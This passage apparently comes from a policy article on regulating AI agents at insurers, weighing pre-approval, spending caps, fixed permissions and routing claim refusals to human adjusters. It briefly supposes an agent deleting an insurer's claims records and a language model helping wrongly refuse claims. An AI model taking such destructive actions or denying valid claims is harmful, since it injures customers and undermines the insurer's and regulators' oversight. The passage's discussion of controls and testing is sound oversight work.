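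Everyday uses produce more evidence, but that evidence is less informative than insurance claims. When a language model helps refuse a claim, the insurer may never learn that the refusal was wrong unless the customer appeals. Complaints can help, but Miguel Romero of the NAIC said in August that regulators had heard people were increasingly using AI to write them, which can make the underlying problem harder to identify.

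### Whether to require approval first

Approval would matter most where a mistake can't be undone. A report within 72 hours does little to help an insurer whose agent has deleted its claims records, and even less after a catastrophe. A regulator who can refuse a system can also insist on better tests before anyone relies on it, as the FDA did with radiology software. Fines alone may not deter developers enough. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million, at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any developer above the law's threshold.

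The practical arguments against approval are strong for general-purpose models. A regulator would need a legal standard for refusing a model, and none of the three state laws contains one. Reviewers would have to anticipate what millions of customers might do with the model, and the AISI result shows that a larger compute budget can make an approved model more capable. Slow reviews could delay updates that fix security flaws. Approval could also give false reassurance, as when a consulting firm described the NAIC's technical report on its model as acceptance.

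These objections are weaker when a state reviews one agent at one insurer. The insurer can state the agent's job, fix its permissions, and limit the damage it can do. If the agent can make at most 200 claims payments a day of up to $500 each, it can't pay out more than $100,000 before the next day's check. The state could approve those limits, test that the agent can't exceed them, and require a new filing only when the insurer wants to raise them or add a tool. A new version of the language model would have to pass the same tests but wouldn't need separate approval.

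A spending limit doesn't protect a customer whose valid claim the agent refuses. DeMarco said Microsoft recommends keeping humans involved in such decisions. The insurer could let the agent pay small claims on its own but send every proposed refusal to an adjuster. It could also include the results of its planted-error tests in the filing.
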